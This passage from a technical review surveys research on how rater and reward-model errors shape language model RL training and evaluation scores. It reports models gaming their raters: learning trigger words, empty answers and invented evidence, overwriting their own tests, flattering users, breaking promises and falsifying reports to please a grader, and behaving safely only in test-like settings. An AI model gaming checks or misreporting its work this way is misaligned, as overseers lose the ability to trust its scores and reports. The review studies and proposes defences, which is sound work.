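In the simplest version of the mathematics, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, training adds J/β to the log-odds of a good response, where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out right half the time and a perfect rater would bring it to 95%. The rater in the running example adds only 80% as much to the log-odds, so the model stops at about 91%, however long training continues. Rad and colleagues derive a similar balance for GRPO but didn't test it, because they ran their experiments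 without the penalty.

El Mansouri and colleagues trained with a penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. According to Gupta and Joshi, random flips lowered their models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Part of that loss came from the team's decision to switch off clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can change the model. Restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

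### Errors that follow a pattern

Real raters can do more damage than these formulas suggest. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, AI raters with an accuracy of 81% or less left the model worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad answers, 81% accuracy corresponds to J = 0.62, which should be ample if the errors are random. Some systematic errors lead to collapse because the model learns to trigger them. Others can't be exploited this way, and their effects range from almost nothing to a steady loss of accuracy.

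Wrong rejections mainly deprive the model of rewards it should have had. Xu and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, examined 226,000 responses that a maths checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Models trained with the uncorrected checker learned more slowly at first and finished with an average score of 51.82, compared with 54.46 when a small language model identified correct answers that the checker had rejected. If a checker rejects correct answers across a whole type of problem, progress on that type can stop. But a model can sometimes get around the error. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the model started answering in Chinese when the checker rejected answers in English.

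Incomplete software tests accept some wrong programs, but training on them can do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on the original tests for a set of Python problems with training on stricter ones. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points. The theory predicts that when J is above zero, wrong acceptances won't multiply during training and will eventually disappear. They didn't multiply, but in two of the three model families they didn't clearly decline either. Despite the small average difference in accuracy, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in tasks that a check before training could have identified.

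Wrong answer keys are worse, particularly if the wrong answers are ones the model tends to give. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started from a set of maths problems that earlier researchers had labelled with a Qwen model's own mistakes. They removed the 16.4% of problems whose labels turned out to be correct or too doubtful to keep. Training on the remaining 12,769 problems left the model 9 points less accurate on MATH-500 than training with a correct key. When they mixed correct and wrong answers, the loss in accuracy across the benchmarks grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%.

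The model earned far more reward from the wrong key than from the right one, because the wrong key rewarded answers the model already favoured. It also wrote shorter solutions than the untrained model and solved fewer problems when both had several attempts. On a single attempt it still beat the untrained model, even though a key with no correct answers can't have a J above zero. But it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box, because it had learned the format from the wrong key as well as the mistakes.

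*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes between active and inactive wrong labels. A wrong label is active if the model sometimes produces the answer it contains, so that training reinforces that answer. If the model never produces it, the label is inactive and the model learns nothing from the question. Zhu and Kang found that training on a key made entirely of random integers from 1 to 1,000 left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy, although by this reasoning such labels should be fairly harmless. They don't explain why. Perhaps the few chance matches were enough to teach the model to guess.

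Human mistakes in real data had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with the database queries that answer them, and had to correct 372. Five large models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

These results seem to conflict with the robustness that others report. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model already favoured. This difference can't explain the disagreement with Rahman and colleagues, who also used the model's own mistakes and saw little harm with up to 30% of the answer key corrupted. The disagreement may partly depend on what counts as harm. A loss of 1.5 points is easy to overlook on a training curve, but it matters to a developer choosing between two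 datasets. Rahman and colleagues also trained only on problems that the model could sometimes solve, which may have limited the harm.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a calibration set has revealed the rater's error rates, a developer can adjust the rewards. An accepted or rejected response has an expected reward of a + J if it is good and a if it is bad, so the correction subtracts a and divides by J:

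corrected reward = (reward − a) / J

For the rater in the running example, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125 for an acceptance and (0 − 0.1)/0.8 = −0.125 for a rejection. A good response then receives 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average, and a bad one receives 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, the same as with a perfect rater.

The correction makes the pushes larger, which can make up for lost speed or offset the penalty for drifting, but it also enlarges the random variation and adds no information about any particular response. With J = 0.1, it multiplies both the pushes and the variation by ten. Developers have to apply it after GRPO has compared the responses in a group, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it.

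Another version needs only the rate of wrong rejections. Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues estimated that rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule checker's rejections to a small AI verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected certain formats. With unmodified checkers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on maths by correcting reward model scores with error rates from a calibration set.

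Zhu and Kang tested Cai's method on maths problems with half the answers in the key wrong. They gave it the true error rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate, but it did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. Four other modified training algorithms did no better, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than plain GRPO trained with a correct key. Cai's method also failed on the database queries.

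Correcting for the average error rate fails because the average doesn't show which questions have the wrong answer. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 questions out of 100. The checker may be perfect on the other 80 and need no correction there, but on each of those 20 it rewards the same wrong answer every time the model gives it. A correction that makes every training update 25% larger also makes the updates towards those wrong answers 25% larger.

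The better remedy is to correct the labels. Zhu and Kang did this with a combination of AI and human checking. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* proposes a less laborious method, which replaces a doubtful label with the model's own majority answer if that answer stays the same and becomes more frequent over time. With 10% to 90% of the labels wrong, this improved results by 3.6% to 3.9% on average on tests similar to the training problems. The method relies on the majority answer becoming right as training proceeds, so a mistake the model makes consistently could remain.

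### Why did random rewards improve Qwen?

One result seems to contradict the theory. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers, so J was zero. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2, another open model, improved little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits the size of each change to the model during training. The effects of random rewards should cancel out, but clipping can stop them from cancelling exactly and reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, which works well on these problems, so strengthening that habit would raise its accuracy even though the rewards contain no information.

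*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training might therefore have helped it recall answers instead of working them out. On a new set of problems that the model couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

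A third explanation is that strong models can improve under almost any reward. Chen and colleagues calculate that clipping has too small an effect to account for the gains, and they report gains in models other than Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that uninformative rewards helped Llama, though only on two types of task. Llama used little code on those tasks, so a habit of writing code can't explain every case.

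Memorisation probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, because the benefit of random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a maths competition held after Qwen was trained. It doesn't easily explain Llama's gains on other tasks, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The dispute also casts some doubt on the reward-flipping results, since Lv and colleagues tested a closely related Qwen model on MATH-500. A run with random rewards is a useful control in any such experiment, because it shows how much of the improvement doesn't depend on the rater.

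### Noisy human preferences

Most of this evidence comes from maths and programming, where answers are right or wrong. RLHF relies on human preferences instead. If raters comparing two responses pick the one they like less at random with probability e, a true preference P for response A appears in the data as

e + (1 − 2e) × P

With a random error rate of e = 10%, a preference of 90 to 10 looks like 82 to 18. The lead shrinks from 80 points to 64, a factor of 1 − 2e = 0.8, which is J again. Random mistakes make preferences look weaker but don't reverse them, so a reward model can still learn the right order if it has enough data. For close comparisons, it needs about 1/0.8², or 1.6, times as many choices to be equally precise.

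Lv and colleagues tested how accurate the reward model has to be. They used HelpSteer3, a set of about 40,000 requests, each with two responses that several people had rated for helpfulness. They trained reward models that agreed with the human choice 85%, 75% and 65% of the time, then used each to train a copy of Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' responses to 200 requests. The model trained with the 85% reward model beat the model trained with the 75% one by only 4 percentage points (wins minus losses), but beat the model trained with the 65% one by 25 points. Three graduate students who judged the responses reached similar conclusions.

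The drop between 75% and 65% may not come from accuracy alone. The weakest reward model also gave most responses scores close to 0.5, so even when it ranked responses correctly, their scores differed little. The experiment also tests noisy preferences only indirectly, because Lv and colleagues varied how much training the reward models got, not how many mistakes the human raters made.

Extra data doesn't help when raters share a bias, because the reward model learns the bias. Methods designed for random noise may not remove it. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study of preference-based training by Li, Kethireddy and Das, in which errors that depended on features of the responses badly degraded a leading noise-resistant method in some settings. In those settings, a method with no explicit noise correction often did better.

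## What happens when a model learns to trigger its rater's mistakes?

Random errors mostly slow training down, but errors that depend on something the model controls can become more common. Usually, a few of the model's thousands of answers happen to contain a feature that the rater wrongly accepts, such as an invented citation. Those answers earn a reward, so training makes the feature a little more common. The rater then makes the same mistake more often, which rewards the feature again. The rater's error rate rises because the model's outputs have changed, even though the rater is the same.

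### How one shortcut takes over

Suppose the rater in the running example accepts every sentence that has a citation, whether or not the sentence is true. Among sentences without a citation, it rejects all the false ones and one in nine of the true ones. At the start, half of the chatbot's sentences are true, and one in ten sentences has a citation, among both the true and the false. The rater therefore accepts 10% of the false sentences and rejects 10% of the true ones, so J is 0.8, as before.

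In a simple model of training, each round doubles the odds of an output that always earns the reward, relative to one that never does. A true sentence without a citation earns the reward eight times out of nine, so its odds grow by a factor of 2^(8/9), or about 1.85. The chatbot then develops like this:

| Round | Sentences the rater accepts | Sentences that are true | False sentences the rater accepts | J |
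|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 81% | 79% | 47% | 0.43 |
| 7 | 91% | 85% | 93% | −0.03 |
| 30 | 97% | 65% | 100% | −0.05 |
| 60 | over 99% | 52% | 100% | −0.01 |

The flawed rater is useful at first, because it gets rid of false sentences without citations. By round 7, almost every remaining false sentence has a citation, J has fallen to about zero, and accuracy peaks. After that, J is slightly negative, since the rater still rejects some true sentences but hardly any false ones, and accuracy drifts back to 50%. The share of sentences that the rater accepts rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was steadily improving.

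The wrong rejections cause the decline. If the rater never rejected a true sentence, accuracy would rise to 91% and stay there, because every remaining output would earn the same reward, leaving no differences for GRPO to train on. The example also assumes that adding a citation doesn't change how likely a sentence is to be true. In practice, such features often do affect accuracy, and experiments suggest that this matters a great deal.

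### Planted triggers

In their experiments with planted errors, Egashira and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each model wrote 256 answers per step, four to each question, for 500 steps. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% of new problems right and OLMo 16.2%. Afterwards, they scored as follows:

| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
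|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a certain formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did far less harm than one that accepted a single word. By about step 50, the verifier with the near-miss error was accepting almost every wrong answer, which left the model with little to learn from.

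The two trigger words had such different effects because different habits came with them. A model that opened with "Certainly" still reasoned much as before and often got the sum right. A model that learned to produce "python" wrote something that looked like a program, then presented a made-up number as the program's output, and training had rewarded this whole pattern.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage:

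conditional advantage = average true advantage of the outputs that contain the trigger

The true advantage is what GRPO would calculate from a perfect verifier's rewards. In the Danube example, where one answer in four is right, the right answer has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A trigger found in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2, which is about +0.58. A trigger found only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

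The team then trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four show the range of results:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

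Rewarding "reason step by", a common phrase associated with wrong answers, caused collapse, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. Rewarding phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau, even when the phrases started out rare, because they spread along with correct reasoning. "Let me verify" was both rare and associated with wrong answers, so it died out as the model learned to get its rewards by answering correctly.

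A trigger also has to earn the reward reliably for a model to learn to exploit it. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error at all and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage depends on a perfect verifier's rewards, so it doesn't change with how often the flawed verifier makes the mistake. A simpler explanation is that right answers always earned the reward, whereas the trigger earned it only half the time.

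The models also have to be able to produce the trigger. When the verifier accepted wrong answers of a particular length, most models couldn't hit that length consistently, and training was usually just slower. The error was easiest to exploit when the length was close to what the model would have written anyway. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the error triggered by that word had no effect on it.

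None of this is visible in the verifier's error rate before training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that a verifier accepted, so that it accepted only those that were too high or only those that were too low. The new verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, possibly because it pushed all their errors in the same direction. Two errors can also interact. One verifier rejected answers in English and accepted answers containing "Certainly". It only delayed Qwen, which switched to Chinese and so stopped using the word, but it made OLMo collapse.

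These models are small, and the errors are much cruder than a careful developer would leave in place. The team also found the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo, but all the experiments use the same type of arithmetic problem.

### Errors nobody planted

Models also find rater mistakes that no researcher planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, who trained a model on maths problems using an AI rater's yes-or-no verdicts. Five of ten runs collapsed. Within about 170 steps, the models had mostly settled into submitting empty answers, which the rater accepted. The runs differed in their random seeds, so whether a model discovered the error seems to have depended largely on chance. In a similar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of a model's outputs became a stock phrase of the kind that introduces an explanation.

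Higher accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't guarantee that a rater is harder to exploit in training. Huang and colleagues found that AI verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on such a set but easier to exploit. In training with one AI verifier, which had been fine-tuned to write out its assessment, the reward and the model's true accuracy diverged at around step 450. Rule-based checkers can also fail if they test the wrong thing. One checker for logic puzzles was supposed to reward models for finding a general rule, but it only compared their predicted labels with the right ones. Models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and one of them did this up to 74% of the time on hard puzzles.

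The closest match to the running example is perhaps the medical-rubric study mentioned earlier, in which a weak AI rater credited answers with criteria they hadn't met. Gupta and Joshi report that, judged against a panel of leading models, the rater had a wrong acceptance rate of 10.3% and a wrong rejection rate of 6.8%, so J = 0.83. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers hadn't actually met grew from 39% to 65%. These percentages cover only credits that the original model hadn't earned, so they aren't wrong acceptance rates. But they show that most of the model's later "improvement" was spurious, even though the rater had looked slightly better than the one in the running example.

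Models find some rater errors much faster than others. When researchers gave AI raters eight biases, models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Models took longer to find biases that were less related to the task. Prior experience also matters. In a puzzle where models could overwrite the program that tested their answers, two of eight learned to do so from training alone. Researchers then gave six models worked examples before this training, and 1.2% of the examples contained cheating. Two of the six started cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

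Some of the rise in error rates may occur without exploitation, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a test, done outside training, in which an AI verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A developer who sees a rater accept wrong answers more often during training therefore can't assume that the model has learned to exploit the rater's mistakes, although the effect on later training is much the same.

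The feedback between a model and its rater's mistakes is most direct when the model rates itself. In one common method, the model answers a question several times and training rewards the most frequent answer. Tan and colleagues show that this works well when the majority is right but badly when it is confidently wrong. Suppose five of eight responses give the same wrong answer, two give the right one and one gives a different wrong answer. Those five earn a reward and the two right ones don't, so seven of the eight rewards are wrong. Training then makes that wrong answer more common. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

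Tan and colleagues reduced the problem by having several models pool their answers, which made it harder for each model to confirm its own mistakes. Their method beat the best self-rating method they tested by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training with an answer key. However, the method depends on the models making different mistakes, and AI models' errors are often correlated.

### When people are the raters

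Researchers first studied the problem systematically in reward models, which stand in for human raters during RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained language models to score well with the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they found that the large model's score roughly followed

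true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. The constant α sets how fast the score rises early on, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gains. According to this formula, the true score peaks and then returns to its starting value once d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. A developer can avoid most of the loss by stopping early, but needs a better rater to know when to stop.

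Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that Rafailov and colleagues later found similar overoptimization in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues showed that training can also exploit people's own mistakes. They gave people a few minutes to judge models' answers to reading comprehension and programming questions, before and after RLHF. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming ones. The trained models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs whose faults were harder to see.

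Later work helps explain when this happens. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe an analysis by Shapira and colleagues of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The direction of change depends on the covariance between agreement and reward in the original model's answers, so training will make the model more agreeable if its agreeable answers already tend to earn higher rewards. A developer can therefore measure part of the risk before training by comparing the rewards of agreeable and disagreeable answers, but the analysis doesn't show which of the many other habits to compare.

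Oliveira and colleagues found in 2025 that people can accept fluent wrong answers even when nobody has trained the model to fool them. Training on such judgments makes this existing problem worse, and the resulting model can reach the public, as happened that year with a flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw.

### Seeking reward in general

In all of these cases, a model had to find by chance a feature that its rater wrongly accepted. A model that can work out what its rater wants could skip this step and exploit a mistake at the first opportunity, even one that no earlier output had revealed.

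*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training makes models more inclined to do this. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the automatic rater that scores its outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly, because a model that aims for reward behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developer intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

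The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described the grader as preferring one style of Python code and users or OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped, then compared the code that the two copies wrote:

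gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference. The parties' preferences had to conflict because, in early trials, models that learned about only one party's preference often inferred that the others shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognise this as a test and change its behaviour.

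To check the method, they trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party. The gaps nearly always pointed to that party. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b had already favoured the grader, and the extra training may not have fully reversed this.

The team then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets but smaller and mixed on the other two.

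Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
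|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so believing in a ruthless grader didn't make it less honest. The 9% result is striking because it shows that the model could keep its promise, and mostly did when it thought the grader would reward that. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar pattern.

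Models that had learned to cheat on tests were even more sensitive to the grader. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

The effect may not occur in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such change. Olmo 3 is a good test case because it is an open model with published training data, but its training differed from o3's in many ways, and it remains unclear which of those differences matter.

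Whether a model learns to seek reward may depend partly on how varied its training is. In *Physics of RL*'s toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests this may be because widely applicable patterns of thought get reinforced in more situations. Most such arguments are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework to help test them by measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

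The doubling rule from the citation example shows how much variety could matter. Suppose a developer spreads 20 rounds of training evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is rewarded in two rounds, so its odds grow by a factor of 4. A habit of working out what the grader wants is rewarded in all 20 rounds, so its odds grow by a factor of about a million. The habit could start more than 200,000 times rarer than the trick and still end up more common. Real models don't learn each strategy separately, so these numbers only illustrate the argument.

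Developers usually stop a model from relying on a narrow shortcut by training it on tasks where the shortcut fails. That should work against invented citations or keywords that happen to score well, but if the argument is right, it may also favour a model that looks for whatever each new grader rewards. Such a model would be hard to spot from its scores. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that hidden shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in situations that look like tests, could spread while a model's normal performance score stayed the same or improved.

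### Defences tested during training

Correcting for known error rates, as described for random errors, doesn't help here because it changes the size of the rewards but not their order. A false sentence with a citation still gets as much reward as any true one. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

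Occasional trusted checks can help a lot. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with the perfect one on some training steps. For errors that caused a plateau, one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay, because once the flawed verifier accepts everything, the model learns only from the trusted steps. For the "python" error, infrequent checks only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a trusted check on every second step.

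In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so they might go back to exploiting it if the trusted checks stopped. The checks also require many trusted ratings. With 256 answers per step for 500 steps, checking every tenth step takes 12,800 ratings, and checking every second step takes 64,000. An arithmetic program can easily supply that many, but it would be a great deal of work for human experts.

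Li, Wu and Liu instead tried to make the rater harder to fool by fine-tuning it on inputs that had fooled it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this cut the average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42 over ten runs, and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found inputs that fooled the fine-tuned raters between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

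The "python" trigger, which worked half the time, suggests that those remaining errors may not matter much if honest work earns more reward. A trick that works 31% of the time earns less than honest work on a problem the model solves 80% of the time, but more on a problem it solves 5% of the time. This fits another finding in the survey, that models able to tamper with their own tests did so most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce. Hardening is therefore likely to be least reliable on the most difficult tasks, where developers also have the most trouble checking the answers themselves.

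Structural checks make a particular shortcut useless. For the logic puzzles, researchers checked that a rule still worked on an equivalent version of the puzzle, which a memorised list of labels can't pass. This kept the gap between the reward and true performance near zero. Another team found that models exploited a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps, so the team used that reward model only when every response to a question had failed the ordinary check. This meant its score could never outweigh a correct answer. Both fixes work well for the problem they address, but someone has to identify the shortcut first.

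In a more experimental approach, Wu and Tang found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with taking shortcuts, and reduced the reward for responses that showed it strongly. In a model that had been tampering with its tests on 99.9% of attempts, this lowered the rate to 24.9% and raised the share of programming problems it solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same pattern only after training, when the model wrote its answers, lowered the tampering rate only to 72.3%.

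Developers can at least tell whether something is going wrong by checking the rater on the model's latest outputs, as Gupta and Joshi recommend. The wrong acceptance rate is a clearer sign of trouble than the share of accepted sentences that are false. In the citation example, the wrong acceptance rate rises from 10% at the start to 93% in round 7, while the share of accepted sentences that are false rises only from 10% to 15%, which is easy to miss in a small sample. But measuring the wrong acceptance rate requires finding enough false sentences, including ones the rater rejected. Reading the wrongly accepted sentences might reveal the problem faster, since every one of them has a citation.

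A model that seeks reward in general would be harder to correct. Højmark and colleagues argue that penalising its bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader wants in that situation, without changing its tendency to seek reward. They cite earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

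## How do rater errors distort evaluation scores and rankings?

In evaluation, a rater's mistakes distort a model's score without changing the model. They can make a model look better or worse than it is, or rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Testing on more questions doesn't help, because the rater keeps making the same mistakes. A small set of reference labels can help if the evaluator uses it correctly.

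### From true accuracy to measured score

Evaluators usually report the share of a model's answers that the rater accepts. On average, that share follows the same formula as the average reward in training:

measured score = a + J × s

As before, s is the share of answers that are right, a is the wrong acceptance rate, and J is 1 − a − b, where b is the wrong rejection rate. A model's expected score is a + Js. The rater in the running example has a = 0.1 and J = 0.8, so a model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 66%. One that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 20% of the time scores 26%. Strong models look worse than they are because nearly all their answers are right, and a rater can only misjudge a right answer by rejecting it. Weak models look better than they are for the opposite reason.

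The two kinds of mistake cancel when the true accuracy s equals a/(a + b), which is 50% for the rater in the running example. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a rater that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This rater overstates accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when the true value is above 75%. When they simulated tests of 1,000 answers with this rater, the usual 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy levels.

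A comparison between two models is safer, as long as the rater has the same error rates on both. The term a is part of both scores, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other:

measured gap = J × true gap

Suppose Model A is right 70% of the time and Model B 65%. The rater in our running example scores them at 66% and 62%, so Model A still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4. The main drawback is that the evaluator needs about 1.6 times as many test questions to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

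### How a ranking gets reversed

Now suppose Model B writes in a confident style that the rater finds convincing, so the rater accepts 25% of its wrong answers instead of 10%. Model B's score becomes 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 67.25%, above Model A's 66%. Model B ranks higher whenever the rater accepts more than about 21% of its wrong answers.

More data makes this mistake more convincing. With 1,000 answers per model, the 95% confidence interval for Model B's lead runs from −2.9 to +5.4 points, so a careful evaluator would call it a tie. With 100,000 answers, it runs from +0.8 to +1.7 points, and the same evaluator would confidently name the wrong winner. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were on the test, not for the rater's consistent leniency towards Model B.

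Real AI raters favour some models over others. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five AI raters judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted. The answers came from nine models, which form 36 pairs of models to rank. The rankings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each disagreed with the human ranking on two of those 36 pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each disagreed on six, and GPT-6 Luna disagreed on 15. A random ranking would disagree on about 18.

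Many of the disagreements depended on which company made the model. Luna scored Anthropic's models 24.5 percentage points higher than the human voters did. Haiku, itself an Anthropic model, scored them 10.4 points lower. The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, but the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 raters both ranked it fourth.

Extra verdicts from the same rater didn't settle these disagreements. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models where at least 60% of voters preferred the same one. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' favourite on 22 of them with 25 verdicts per pair. Luna did not reliably pick it on 16 pairs, nor Opus 5.5 on eight, at any sample size up to 100 verdicts per pair.

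Requiring a second rater to agree caught some errors but not others. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs with a clear human favourite, and was right on only seven. Keeping only the conclusions that Haiku also reached left eight, of which seven were right, but it left 15 pairs with no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite were both wrong about the same pair, so checking one against the other didn't catch the error. Without human votes, an evaluator couldn't tell whether two raters agreed because they were both right or because they had made the same mistake.

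The voters aren't necessarily right, since they were members of the public saying which answer they liked. Han and Kim suggest that larger models' judgments may depend more on correctness and less on presentation, though they didn't test this. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results.

An evaluator also can't assume that a new rater has the same biases as an old one. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen AI raters and found that the cheap ones strongly preferred longer answers, while the most advanced showed no such preference. Other biases are more persistent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the order of the answers affected more accurate raters less, but one of the better ones, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was swapped.

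### Two ways to correct a score

If the evaluator knows the rater's error rates, they can correct the score in the same way as a reward:

corrected score = (measured score − a) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also make both kinds of mistakes. For Model A, it gives (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 70%, the true accuracy. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate a and J from a calibration set, which is much harder without reference labels. The correction also works poorly when the behaviour is very rare, because the rater's mistakes can outnumber the real cases.

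Dividing by J enlarges any random error in the measured score and in the estimate of a. The standard error grows in proportion to 1/J, so the variance, which is its square, grows in proportion to 1/J². With J = 0.8 the variance is about 1.6 times as large, and with J = 0.2 it is 25 times as large. Lee and colleagues give the full formula:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + s² × b(1 − b)/m₁] / J²

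Here p is the measured score, n is the number of answers it covers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set. AI ratings cost little, so the evaluator can make n large enough that the first term is negligible. The other two terms shrink only with more reference labels.

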